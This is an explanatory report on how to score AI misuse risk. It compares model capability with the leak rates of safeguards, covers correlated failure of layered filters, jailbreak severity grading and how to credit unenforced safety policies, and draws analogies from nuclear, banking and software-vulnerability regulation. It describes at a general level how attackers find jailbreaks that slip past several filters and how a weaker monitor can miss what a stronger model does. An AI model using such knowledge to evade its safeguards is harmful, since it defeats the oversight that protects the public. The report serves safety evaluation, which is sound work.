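The timing of a test can change a net score more than the quality of the testing does. Model B's safeguards might leak 15% of attempts for 50 weeks of the year, and 60% for the two weeks it takes to fix a new jailbreak. A rater who tests during those two weeks would publish a score of 48, and one who tests at any other time would publish 12. The average over the year would be about 13, but that may understate the harm, because attackers are likely to rush to use a jailbreak while it works.

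All of these figures also assume that the developer is running the safeguards it says it has.

### Layers that fail together

The best-defended models have several layers of safeguards, and it is tempting to test each layer separately and multiply the leak rates. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful attempts, the product is 1%. That is correct only if the second filter is no worse at catching the attempts that got past the first. The general formula is

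combined leak rate = leak rate of the first layer × share of those leaks that the second layer also misses

A model with a capability of 80 and two filters that each miss 10% could have a net score from 0 to 8.

| Share of the first filter's leaks that the second also misses | Combined leak rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| 10% (independent failures) | 1% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 5% | 4 |
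| All | 10% | 8 |

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers and compare them to the design of planes, which can land safely after losing an engine. A second engine is a good backup if a part breaks in the first, but not if both run on contaminated fuel. Filters that read only text may share a weakness because the same disguised request can get past all of them. Timm and colleagues suggest adding monitors that check the model's internal signals. These monitors are often harder to get past than text filters alone. Adding a different kind of safeguard should lower the combined leak rate more than adding another text filter.

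The UK AI Security Institute says layers can also fail because a weaker monitoring model may not be able to interpret everything that the stronger model it monitors can. If a developer upgrades only the main model, a leak rate measured on the old pair may be too low for the new pair.

Attackers make joint failures more likely because they choose what to send. Two filters might make separate mistakes on a random sample of harmful requests, but an attacker looks for the few requests that both filters miss, then reuses them. The jailbreaks that FAR.AI's experienced tester assembled were also more likely than the random ones to work in three or more fields, so a rater shouldn't treat biology and hacking as independent risks either.

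All the strongest systems use layers, and this argument only counts against multiplying the layers' leak rates together. Testers can avoid the problem by attacking the complete system and measuring one leak rate for all the layers together. They would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed a layer.

### How the error carries over

An error in the leak rate affects the net score in proportion to the model's capability:

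uncertainty in net score = capability × uncertainty in leak rate

If each leak rate is uncertain by 10 percentage points, Model A's net score is 20 ± 2.5 and Model B's is 20 ± 8. An error in capability changes the net score by that error times the leak rate.

| | Net score | Range if the leak rate is off by up to 10 points | Range if capability is off by up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 17.5 to 22.5 | 12 to 28 |
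| Model B | 20 | 12 to 28 | 17.5 to 22.5 |
| Model C | 25 | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 |

A rater who wants to be more certain about A should therefore spend the next month testing its capability, while one who wants to be more certain about B should test its safeguards. B could be either the safest or the riskiest of the three models based on the uncertainty in the leak rates alone.

This uncertainty grows with capability. A model with a capability of 160 and a leak rate of 12.5% also scores 20, but the same 10-point error in the leak rate makes its score 20 ± 16. If a company holds its net score steady while its models become more capable, that score becomes less certain with each release, unless the company's safeguard tests become more precise at the same rate.

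The error may be larger than ten points, because FAR.AI's results depended so much on who chose the attacks. The test also probably underestimates the risk, because an attacker with more time may find a more serious weakness than the testers did. Unless the test ignored an important safeguard, such as account bans, B's true score is more likely to be 28 than 12.

Very low leak rates are especially hard to establish. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 divided by the number of independent trials. Showing that a rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

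FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, so the share of such attacks that would work is probably below 0.3%. But Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If 0.3% of those combinations worked, there would be more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. There may be none, and the expert attacks produced none either, but 1,000 random attacks are too few to rule them out. For the same reason, the leaderboard's cost of $14,000 is a minimum.

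### Grading jailbreaks by severity

A count of jailbreaks gives each one equal weight, although one might produce a crude phishing email and another a working attack on a power grid. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common system for rating jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

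Anthropic has published an early draft of a similar scale for cybersecurity, which it is developing with partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores to get a provisional level:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
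- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

If the jailbreak adds nothing, the assessor stops at the first question and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise the scores are added, so a jailbreak that is hard to find can get a lower level than an equally powerful one that is public. This is compensability again, with the limit that the assessor can raise the provisional level (for example, if the jailbreak would take a long time to fix) but can't lower it.

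A shared scale like this would help with the disputes over severity that Gleave and his co-authors describe. It would also show why a leak rate alone is not enough. If each level were five times as serious as the last (an invented figure), one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 25 at CJS-2. A developer could fix 20 of the CJS-2 jailbreaks and greatly improve its leak rate, but most of the danger would remain.

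The scale rates individual jailbreaks, so it can't supply the safeguard figure for a whole model. Its levels also depend on what other tools attackers have. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but a safeguard score calculated from these levels would improve whenever attackers got better tools elsewhere.

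## Should a policy count if it is not enforced?

Testers can measure a leak rate only for safeguards that are running. Some raters also give developers credit for safeguards they have promised, and readers can easily mistake a strong written policy for strong protection.

### Promised, built, switched on, proven

A rating can give credit for a safeguard at any of four points: when the developer promises it in a published policy, when the developer builds it, when it is switched on everywhere the developer offers the model, or when testers show that it stops people who try to get past it. The third point covers access through the app, the API, and cloud partners, as well as access by the developer's own staff and contractors.

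Only a running safeguard stops anything, so the leak rate depends on how many attempts meet the safeguard and how many of those it stops:

leak rate = 1 − (share of attempts that meet the safeguard × share of those that it stops)

Suppose Model B's developer promises in a published policy to use a filter that stops 75% of harmful attempts. A rater who assumes the developer has kept this promise gives Model B a net score of 20. The table shows what the score should be, depending on what the developer has actually done.

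| What the developer has done | Attempts that meet the filter | Share of those stopped | Correct net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published the policy | 0% | – | 80 |
| Built the filter but left it off | 0% | – | 80 |
| Switched it on in the app only, where it works as promised | 60% | 75% | 44 |
| Switched it on in the app only, where it stops half | 60% | 50% | 56 |
| Switched it on everywhere, and it works as promised | 100% | 75% | **20** |

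The policy is the same in every row, but a score of 20 is right only in the last one. In the first two rows, it understates the risk by 60 points. The error is larger for more capable models. Crediting Model A's developer for the same unenforced policy would understate A's risk by only about 19 points, because A is less capable.

The rows for the app are probably too optimistic, because attackers can choose how they reach the model. If they learn that the interface for programmers has no filter, they can all switch to it, and Model B's score goes back to 80.

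### What twelve written policies promise

SaferAI, the Paris nonprofit that models AI-enabled cybercrime, has also scored the written safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than wording that leaves the company a choice ("we may consider").

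The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54% (the study's discussion and conclusion give 51%, but only 54% fits its table of results). Developers could therefore improve a great deal by copying each other, but would still be only about halfway to the benchmark. SaferAI describes the benchmark as aspirational, which is fair, since the industries it comes from have had decades to develop these practices.

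The study scores companies on their written policies, not on whether they follow them. SaferAI acknowledges that a careful company with little paperwork can therefore score too low, and a careless one with detailed promises too high. The researchers also checked only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A company could set its capability thresholds too high to ever be triggered and still get credit for having them.

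Some of the rankings look odd as measures of safety. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, although the Future of Life Institute grades Google DeepMind well above Meta. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI helped write, came third with 24%. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that companies under less pressure to carry out their promises may find it easier to publish ambitious ones. If so, a net score that credits written policies could give the most credit to the companies whose promises are least likely to be tested.

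A rater who wants proof that safeguards work will find little in the frameworks. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on having outsiders repeat the developer's safeguard tests. None included a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The highest score is also out of date, because SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

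### Pledges to pause

The early frameworks included pledges to stop development. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

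All four companies' policies take competitors into account. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements in response to a competitor's release. According to SaferAI, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework newly allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. One of Meta's tests for its most serious risk level is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and the answer can change when another company releases a similar model.

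Anthropic has explained its decision at length. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
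- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- **One company may be unable to meet the strictest standards.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

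Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These are serious reasons, because a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the pledge was meant for the situation in which capability had outrun safeguards, and competitors could be expected to still be racing when that happened. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors paying for billion-dollar training runs would not accept commitments that reduced their returns, according to modelrepublic,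 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic did at least announce and defend its policy change. SaferAI contrasts this with edits that xAI and Google DeepMind made without giving clear reasons. For example, xAI committed to external testing of its safeguards in its February 2025 draft but dropped that commitment from the version it published in August.

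When Anthropic dropped its pledge on 24 February 2026, its filters presumably stopped the same requests as the day before. A net score that credited the pledge would have got worse, while one based on a measured leak rate would have stayed the same. A score of present risk should not have changed. But the pledge mattered for future risk, because it affected how likely Anthropic was to release a more dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

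Policies can also change faster than ratings. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June, but its grading sheets cite the third version, which Anthropic had replaced about a week before that date.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what their models can do.

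Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

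The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored 13%.

The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found too little public evidence, so an average of 53% does not mean that the companies broke 47% of their promises. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and they have good reason to keep some details of their security secret. A company could therefore have excellent protection for its weights and still score zero.

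Other companies got more credit than their conduct deserved. Wang and colleagues gave a point for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers explain that the commitments were too vaguely worded to support a stricter standard.

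The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies passed automatically if their models produce neither. The average was 84% among the eight companies whose models do produce sound or images. A rater who used the 92% figure as a measure of protection would be giving some companies credit for marking content their models can't produce.

### When conduct departs from the rule

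xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but SaferAI notes that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version, published the following month, left the thresholds out.

xAI's final framework mentions safety training and input and output filters. The Future of Life Institute points out that it doesn't say what triggers these safeguards or how xAI judges them against its thresholds. The institute's reviewers also gave xAI a failing grade for current harms and criticised it over reports that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material on a mass scale and that people had used it to "nudify" others, including minors. The framework covers weapons, cyberterrorism and loss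 of control, so these images are not evidence that xAI broke it. But a rater who gave Grok general credit for the framework's output filters would have been badly wrong about this kind of harm.

Anthropic's case is different because its safeguards are among the strongest that outsiders have tested, but its bioweapon filters were still off for those 11 months of exchanges with contractors. The practical danger may have been small, since contractors are a much smaller group than the public. But outsiders testing the public product could not have noticed that the filters were off for contractors. To establish that a safeguard is on everywhere, a rater has to ask the developer for a list of everyone who can use the model and some way to check that list.

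Employees are often the first to know when a safeguard is off, so it matters whether they can speak up. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. These practices make outsiders less likely to hear about other failures, though they don't directly let harmful requests through.

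California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest companies covered, with annual revenue just above $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of revenue. The fine would have little effect on larger companies, although they might care more about the publicity.

The law may also encourage vaguer frameworks, because a company that says it "may" test its safeguards is harder to fine than one that says it "will". SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments can create legal liability, but argues that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. Lower ratings for vague wording could help counter the incentive to be vague.

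### What a checkable promise is worth

Policies can still make AI safer. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop the classifiers it switched on in May 2025, which it needed to meet its own standard for more dangerous models. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that these ideas helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

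This is a company assessing its own policy, but part of its assessment has independent support. FAR.AI tested Anthropic's layered defences and found that they had become very hard to break. We can't tell how much of that work Anthropic would have done anyway, but a public deadline seems likely to have helped, particularly inside a large organisation where safety staff compete with other teams for time and money.

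A published promise also gives outsiders something to check. Without xAI's framework, the missing model card for Grok 4 would have been disappointing but would not have broken a commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also suggest tailoring commitments to each company's role and having companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

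Anthropic's new policy partly follows this advice. It replaces some firm commitments with a published roadmap of goals, which the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and the company promises to grade its own progress openly. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty have found combined. An outsider with access to the results could check whether Anthropic had met that goal. Another goal is to start "moonshot" research projects on security, which Anthropic could do without making its models' weights any safer.

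These are good reasons to publish policies and track whether companies keep them, but they don't justify subtracting the policies from the hazard. If a policy leads a company to build a better filter, testers will find a lower leak rate, and the net score will improve. A rater who also gave credit for the policy would count the same improvement twice.

### Giving credit in stages

A rater could give more credit as the evidence for a safeguard improves, while still recording promises that have not yet had any effect.

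| Evidence | Credit in today's net score | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has published a policy | None | Date, exact commitment and how to check it |
| The developer has built the safeguard | None | What it is meant to stop and when it will be switched on |
| The safeguard is on, but nobody independent has tested it | Part of the claimed effect, where it is on | Which users and products it covers |
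| Independent testers have measured its effect | The measured effect, where it is on | Who tested it, how and when |

Suppose the rater gives half credit for an untested safeguard. If Model B's developer has switched on a filter everywhere and claims that it stops 75% of attempts, the rater counts it as stopping 37.5%, and the net score is 50. If independent testers confirm the claim, the score falls to 20, so the developer has a strong reason to let them test it.

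Half credit is arbitrary. It is too much for a filter that doesn't work and too little for a small company's good filter that nobody has tested. The rater could reduce the second problem by giving more credit to companies that publish their own tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Giving no credit for untested safeguards would be simpler, but it would treat a model with a running filter as if it had none.

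A separate forecast can account for promises. Suppose Model B has no safeguards today and scores 80, and its developer promises to add a filter next quarter that will stop 75% of attempts. If the developer has kept four out of five similar promises on time, the expected share of attempts stopped is 0.80 × 75% = 60%. The forecast for next quarter is then 80 × 0.40 = 32, while today's score remains 80.

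To make such a forecast, the rater needs a record of which promises the developer has kept, delayed, changed and broken. The record should include promises the developer withdrew before they came due. Otherwise, a developer could protect its record by dropping any promise it was about to break.

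## What can be reported instead?

A rater who has measured what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold must decide whether to publish a net figure or its parts. Several older fields have faced the same choice. None is a close match for AI, but their experience suggests some formats that would work for AI ratings.

### Core damage and radioactive release

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses two main estimates to judge the risk from existing power reactors. Core damage frequency is how often an accident would severely damage the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency is how often an accident would let a lot of radioactive material out of the containment building before people nearby could shelter or leave. The benchmarks are one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation and one large early release in 100,000 years.

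Suppose one plant would damage its core once in 20,000 years, and its containment would fail early in one of every 10 such accidents. A second plant would damage its core once in 2,000 years, but its containment would fail early in only one of every 100. Both would have a large early release once in 200,000 years, so they tie, much as Models A and B tie on net score. But the second plant, which has the stronger containment, would damage its core five times as often as the benchmark allows.

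The guidelines in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) apply to both figures when an owner asks to change a plant. The NRC would not normally consider a change that added more than one expected core-damage accident per 100,000 years, however good the containment was.

The NRC does allow some netting. An owner can bundle several changes and argue that their overall effect is acceptable. But if any change raises risk, the owner has to report the effect of each one. The owner also shouldn't trade a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam-generator tube, for a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

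Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, explained to the NRC's commissioners what a separate goal for core damage would add to the agency's health goals, which limit the extra deaths a plant may cause nearby. Core damage is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on the highly variable events after the fuel melts. Used with the health goals, a core damage goal also shows how much the NRC cares about preventing accidents as well as containing them. But a core damage goal alone wouldn't ensure good containment, since a plant with poor containment could meet both it and the health goals. In 1990 the NRC had already told its staff to set minimum criteria for both prevention and mitigation.

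The drawback of a separate limit is that it can be stricter than the net goal. Some plants that met the health goals would have failed a core-damage goal. According to Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, industry representatives objected that raising core damage frequency from a benchmark to a fundamental goal would create a much more conservative standard. Travers instead proposed a goal stated in words rather than numbers. The NRC's commissioners also rejected that proposal, so core damage frequency remained a secondary benchmark.

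Core damage frequency is already partly net, because it credits the pumps, backup generators and shutdown systems that prevent accidents. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a figure much closer to gross, the "unmitigated dose", which is the radiation that someone at the edge of the site would receive if safety equipment failed on a wide scale. The calculation credits only the inherent physical and chemical properties of the material. The NRC would use the result to decide how thoroughly an owner must study a site and how strong the equipment must be, much as AI developers use gross capability to decide which safeguards a model needs. The NRC expects the final rule in December 2026, according to *Executive Order 14300* (2026), its slides for a public meeting.

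Even here the baseline is disputed. In its letter on the plan, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the general approach but asks whether engineers should also assume that the reactor fails to shut down, which could make the accident much worse. AI raters have the same problem when they decide which safeguards to assume are absent.

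Nuclear power is least comparable to AI in its safeguards. Opponents search for weak points in AI safeguards and share them online, and an AI system can gain new abilities when someone connects it to better tools. Containment buildings and reactors don't have these problems. Nuclear risk models are also far more mature, and they still attract criticism. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) responded to critics who pointed out that these models had not predicted the accident at Fukushima. The NRC treats the models' results as one input to its decisions, which seems wise for AI too.

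### Risk weights and plain leverage

Banks must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Risk-based rules count each asset at a fraction of its value, which works rather like a leak rate. The fraction is smaller for assets that look safe, so a bank needs less capital for them.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of assets and $20 billion of capital. If the average risk weight is 15%, the assets count as $150 billion and the bank has a healthy-looking capital ratio of 13.3%. If the correct average weight for the same assets turns out to be 50%, the ratio is only 4%.

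Something like this happened before the 2008 financial crisis. The BIS's *Basel III leverage ratio framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that many banks took on too much debt while their risk-based ratios still looked strong. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded by adding a leverage ratio that ignores the risk weights:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposure

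The Basel Committee's *LEV20 Calculation* requires a leverage ratio of at least 3% at all times. The bank in the example has a ratio of 2%, so it fails however safe its assets look. The committee calls the ratio a "backstop" and kept the risk-based rules alongside it. If the leverage ratio were the only rule, a bank would need as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, and would have a reason to prefer the loan.

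A limit on AI capability could work as a similar backstop against underestimated leak rates. But a bank that fails the test can raise more capital, while an AI developer could only weaken or withhold its model. Bank exposures are also measured in money, so supervisors can add them up, whereas 10 extra points on a hacking test and 10 on a biology test may represent quite different amounts of danger.

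### Emissions and removals

A country's net emissions are what it emits minus what it removes from the air, for example by planting trees. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and removes 100 million has net-zero emissions, and so does one that emits and removes 10 million. If half of each country's removals fail, the first country's net emissions rise to 50 million tonnes and the second's to 5 million.

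The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, recommends that countries set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon. It warns that some countries and oil companies see removal as a way to put off giving up fossil fuels. A combined target makes this easier, because it lets them promise to remove carbon in 2045 instead of cutting emissions today. Separate targets would also show how much removal a plan depends on, so people could judge whether there was enough land, energy and money for it.

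One argument against counting emissions and removals separately is that companies with high emissions might invest less in removal technology if they couldn't use it to offset their emissions. Another is that some methods, such as burning plants for energy and storing the carbon, are hard to split between the two accounts.

Subtracting carbon removals from emissions is easier to defend than subtracting safeguards from AI hazards, because a tonne permanently removed cancels a tonne emitted, while capability and safeguards have no common unit until someone chooses a formula. Working AI safeguards act at the moment of misuse, but much of the planned carbon removal is decades away, so the climate case is more like promised safeguards than tested ones.

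### Severity and risk in software

FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The software's supplier usually provides a base score for how severe the flaw could be in the worst case. An organisation that uses the software can then adjust the score for whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and for its own situation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* lists existing protections and the importance of the affected system among the factors to consider. A flaw with a base score of 9 might score much lower on a machine that has no internet connection.

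FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity, not risk. To make this clear, version 4.0 labels each score by the information it uses. "CVSS-B" scores use only the base information, while the letter T marks added information about threats and E marks added information about the user's environment.

README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* reports that most organisations focus on the base score and don't adapt it. More than half of the 25,000-plus flaws disclosed in 2022 had base scores of high or critical, so the base score gives a security team little help in deciding what to fix first. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* is an attempt to get more users to adapt the score.

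For AI, this suggests that the rater should calculate a net figure as well as the gross one, rather than leave readers to account for the safeguards. A company that adjusts a CVSS score will itself suffer if it overrates its own defences, but when an AI developer overrates its safeguards, most of the victims are other people. Someone other than the developer should therefore check the safeguard figure.

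### Five formats for AI

The simplest format puts capability and leak rate in adjacent columns. Model B's row would show a capability of 80 and a leak rate of 25%. The rater needs no formula, and each figure can have its own date, tester and margin of error. But the columns don't rank the three models, because the more capable ones leak less.

The rater can publish a plot with capability on the horizontal axis and leak rate on the vertical one, much like Concordia AI's frontier plot, and add curves that join points with the same net score. Models A and B are at opposite ends of the curve for 20, and Model C is on the curve for 25. The plot also shows the effect of safeguards failing, which moves a model straight up to a leak rate of 100%. Model B would cross many more curves on the way up than Model A.

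**Raters can report a net figure, but always with the gross one beside it.** Model B's rating would be "20 with safeguards, 80 without", and Model A's "20 with safeguards, 25 without". Readers learn more from this pair of numbers than from capability and leak rate, even though the rater calculates both pairs from the same data. A is at least as safe as the other two models with safeguards and safer than both without them, so it is the safest of the three. B and C remain unranked, because B is safer while the safeguards work and C is safer if they fail.

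**A stress figure.** Here the rater credits only half of the measured protection:

stress score = capability × (1 − ½ × share of attempts stopped)

Model B's safeguards stop 75% of attempts, so the rater counts half of that, 37.5%, and the stress score is 80 × 0.625 = 50. Model A scores 25 × 0.90 = 22.5, and Model C scores 50 × 0.75 = 37.5. Each result is halfway between the model's gross and net scores, the same as if we assumed a 50% chance that every safeguard fails. The stress score shows how much a rating depends on safeguards working as well as they did in testing, and is not a forecast.

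Half is an arbitrary share, so it's worth checking whether another share would change the order. If the rater credits a share *k* of the protection, then

score = gross − *k* × (gross − net)

If the rater trusts a share *k* of the measured protection, Model B scores 80 − 60*k* and Model C scores 50 − 25*k*. The two scores are equal when *k* is about 86%, and B is the riskiest model at any lower share. Model A is the safest at any share below 100% and ties with B at 100%. Choosing half therefore makes little difference to this ranking, although it would matter if a regulator set a maximum score.

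Stress scores also weaken the reward for good safeguards. If Model B's developer stops another 10 in every 100 attempts, B's net score falls by 8 points but its stress score falls by only 4. Even perfect safeguards couldn't bring the stress score below 40, half of B's capability.

The rater can set a **cap**, so that any model above a certain capability gets the worst public rating, whatever its safeguards. If the cap is 60, Model B gets the worst rating, and A and C keep their net scores of 20 and 25. Like the leverage ratio, the cap still works if the safeguard figure is wrong. It is also a non-compensatory method, of the kind some index builders use for environmental damage.

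A cap makes most sense for harms where a single failure would be intolerable, such as a pandemic. For phishing emails, where some failures are tolerable and victims can often recover, it would discard useful information about safeguards. A cap would also give a model at 59 a much better rating than one at 61. A developer whose model scored 58 would have a strong reason not to look for hidden capability, so an independent tester should set the score. Once every leading model is above the cap, it can't help anyone choose between them, though readers would still want to know that they had all crossed it.

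### How the ranking changes

The next table gives the results for the three models. The ranges show how far each score could move if capability and leak rate were each off by up to 10 points.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Safest to riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Net** | 20 (10.5 to 31.5) | 20 (10.5 to 31.5) | 25 (16 to 36) | A and B tie, then C |
| **Stress** | 22.5 (13 to 33) | 50 (40 to 61) | 37.5 (28 to 48) | A, C, B |
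| **Gross** | 25 (15 to 35) | 80 (70 to 90) | 50 (40 to 60) | A, C, B |
| **Cap of 60, then net** | 20 | Over the cap | 25 | A, C, B |
| **Net with gross** | 20, 25 | 20, 80 | 25, 50 | A first; B and C unranked |
| **Capability and leak rate** | 25, 80% | 80, 25% | 50, 50% | No ranking |

Model B ties for safest on the net score but is the riskiest on the stress and gross scores. The net ranges overlap so much that any of the three models could be the safest, while the gross ranges don't overlap at all. On the stress score, C's range partly overlaps both A's and B's, but A's and B's don't overlap. The NRC found a similar advantage in using core damage frequency, which is less uncertain than the health effects that follow.

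The gross ranking is more certain partly because it ignores the safeguards, so its certainty doesn't make it the right ranking. Someone who wants to know how much misuse to expect this year needs an estimate that accounts for safeguards, even if it is less certain. The cap also depends on a fairly accurate capability score. Model C's range reaches 60, so a cautious rater might treat it as being at the cap too.

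### Which format for which decision?

A release decision needs the net score, with its range, for the particular product and users. If the limit is a net score of 30, all three models pass on their central estimates, but the top of each range is above 30. A developer could respond by testing more or by limiting access at first. For the most severe harms, it could also set a cap of 60 on the hazard score before safeguards are subtracted, which would keep Model B from a general release even if its safeguards tested well.

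The developer should base its security against theft on the gross figure, protecting B's weights most carefully, then C's, then A's. If it used net scores, it would protect C's weights most carefully and give A's and B's equal protection.

A public comparison should give the net figure first, with the gross figure beside it. A school could choose between A and B on net score and then see that B depends far more on its safeguards. The stress score is more useful to people who plan for failures, such as regulators, insurers and a developer's incident team. It could help them decide which model to include in an emergency exercise. It would make a poor release limit, though, because better safeguards change it so little.

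To track a model family over time, the plot is the best of the five. Suppose Model C's successor has a capability of 70 and a leak rate of 30%. The net score falls from 25 to 21, which looks like steady progress. On the plot, the model has moved down because it leaks less and a long way to the right because it can do more. The rater can describe the same change with ratios:

change in net score = change in capability × change in leak rate = 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84

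Capability rose by 40%, leaks fell by 40%, and the net score fell by 16%. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the curves of equal net score become straight lines and these changes are easy to compare. Whenever the tests change, the rater should also score a few old models on the new version. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a more dangerous model or a harder test.

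| Decision | Most useful format | What it means for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Net figure with a range, plus a cap for the worst harms | All three pass a limit of 30 on central estimates; B fails a cap of 60 |
| Security of the weights | Gross figure | Protect B most, then C, then A |
| Public comparison | Net figure with the gross one attached | A is safest; B depends most on its safeguards |
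| Planning for failures | Stress figure | Prepare for B first |
| Tracking over time | Plot | Shows whether a score moved because of capability or leaks |

### Objections to showing both figures

Reporting two figures might confuse people. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards expects a similar problem with the unmitigated dose, which it calls "merely a metric calculated under unrealistic conditions". It fears that large values could alarm people about reactors with a reputation for being safe, and it wants the NRC to choose its words carefully.

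That advice also applies to AI. "Capability without safeguards" is clearer than "gross risk", which sounds like a prediction. But the gross figure is less hypothetical for AI than for a reactor, which nobody runs with its safety systems removed. People do use AI models with safeguards removed, including Mythos and altered open-weight models.

People also use pairs like this in daily life. A winter weather forecast may give the air temperature and a lower "feels like" temperature that includes the wind. Most people can use the first to judge whether their pipes might freeze and the second to decide how to dress, without knowing the formula.

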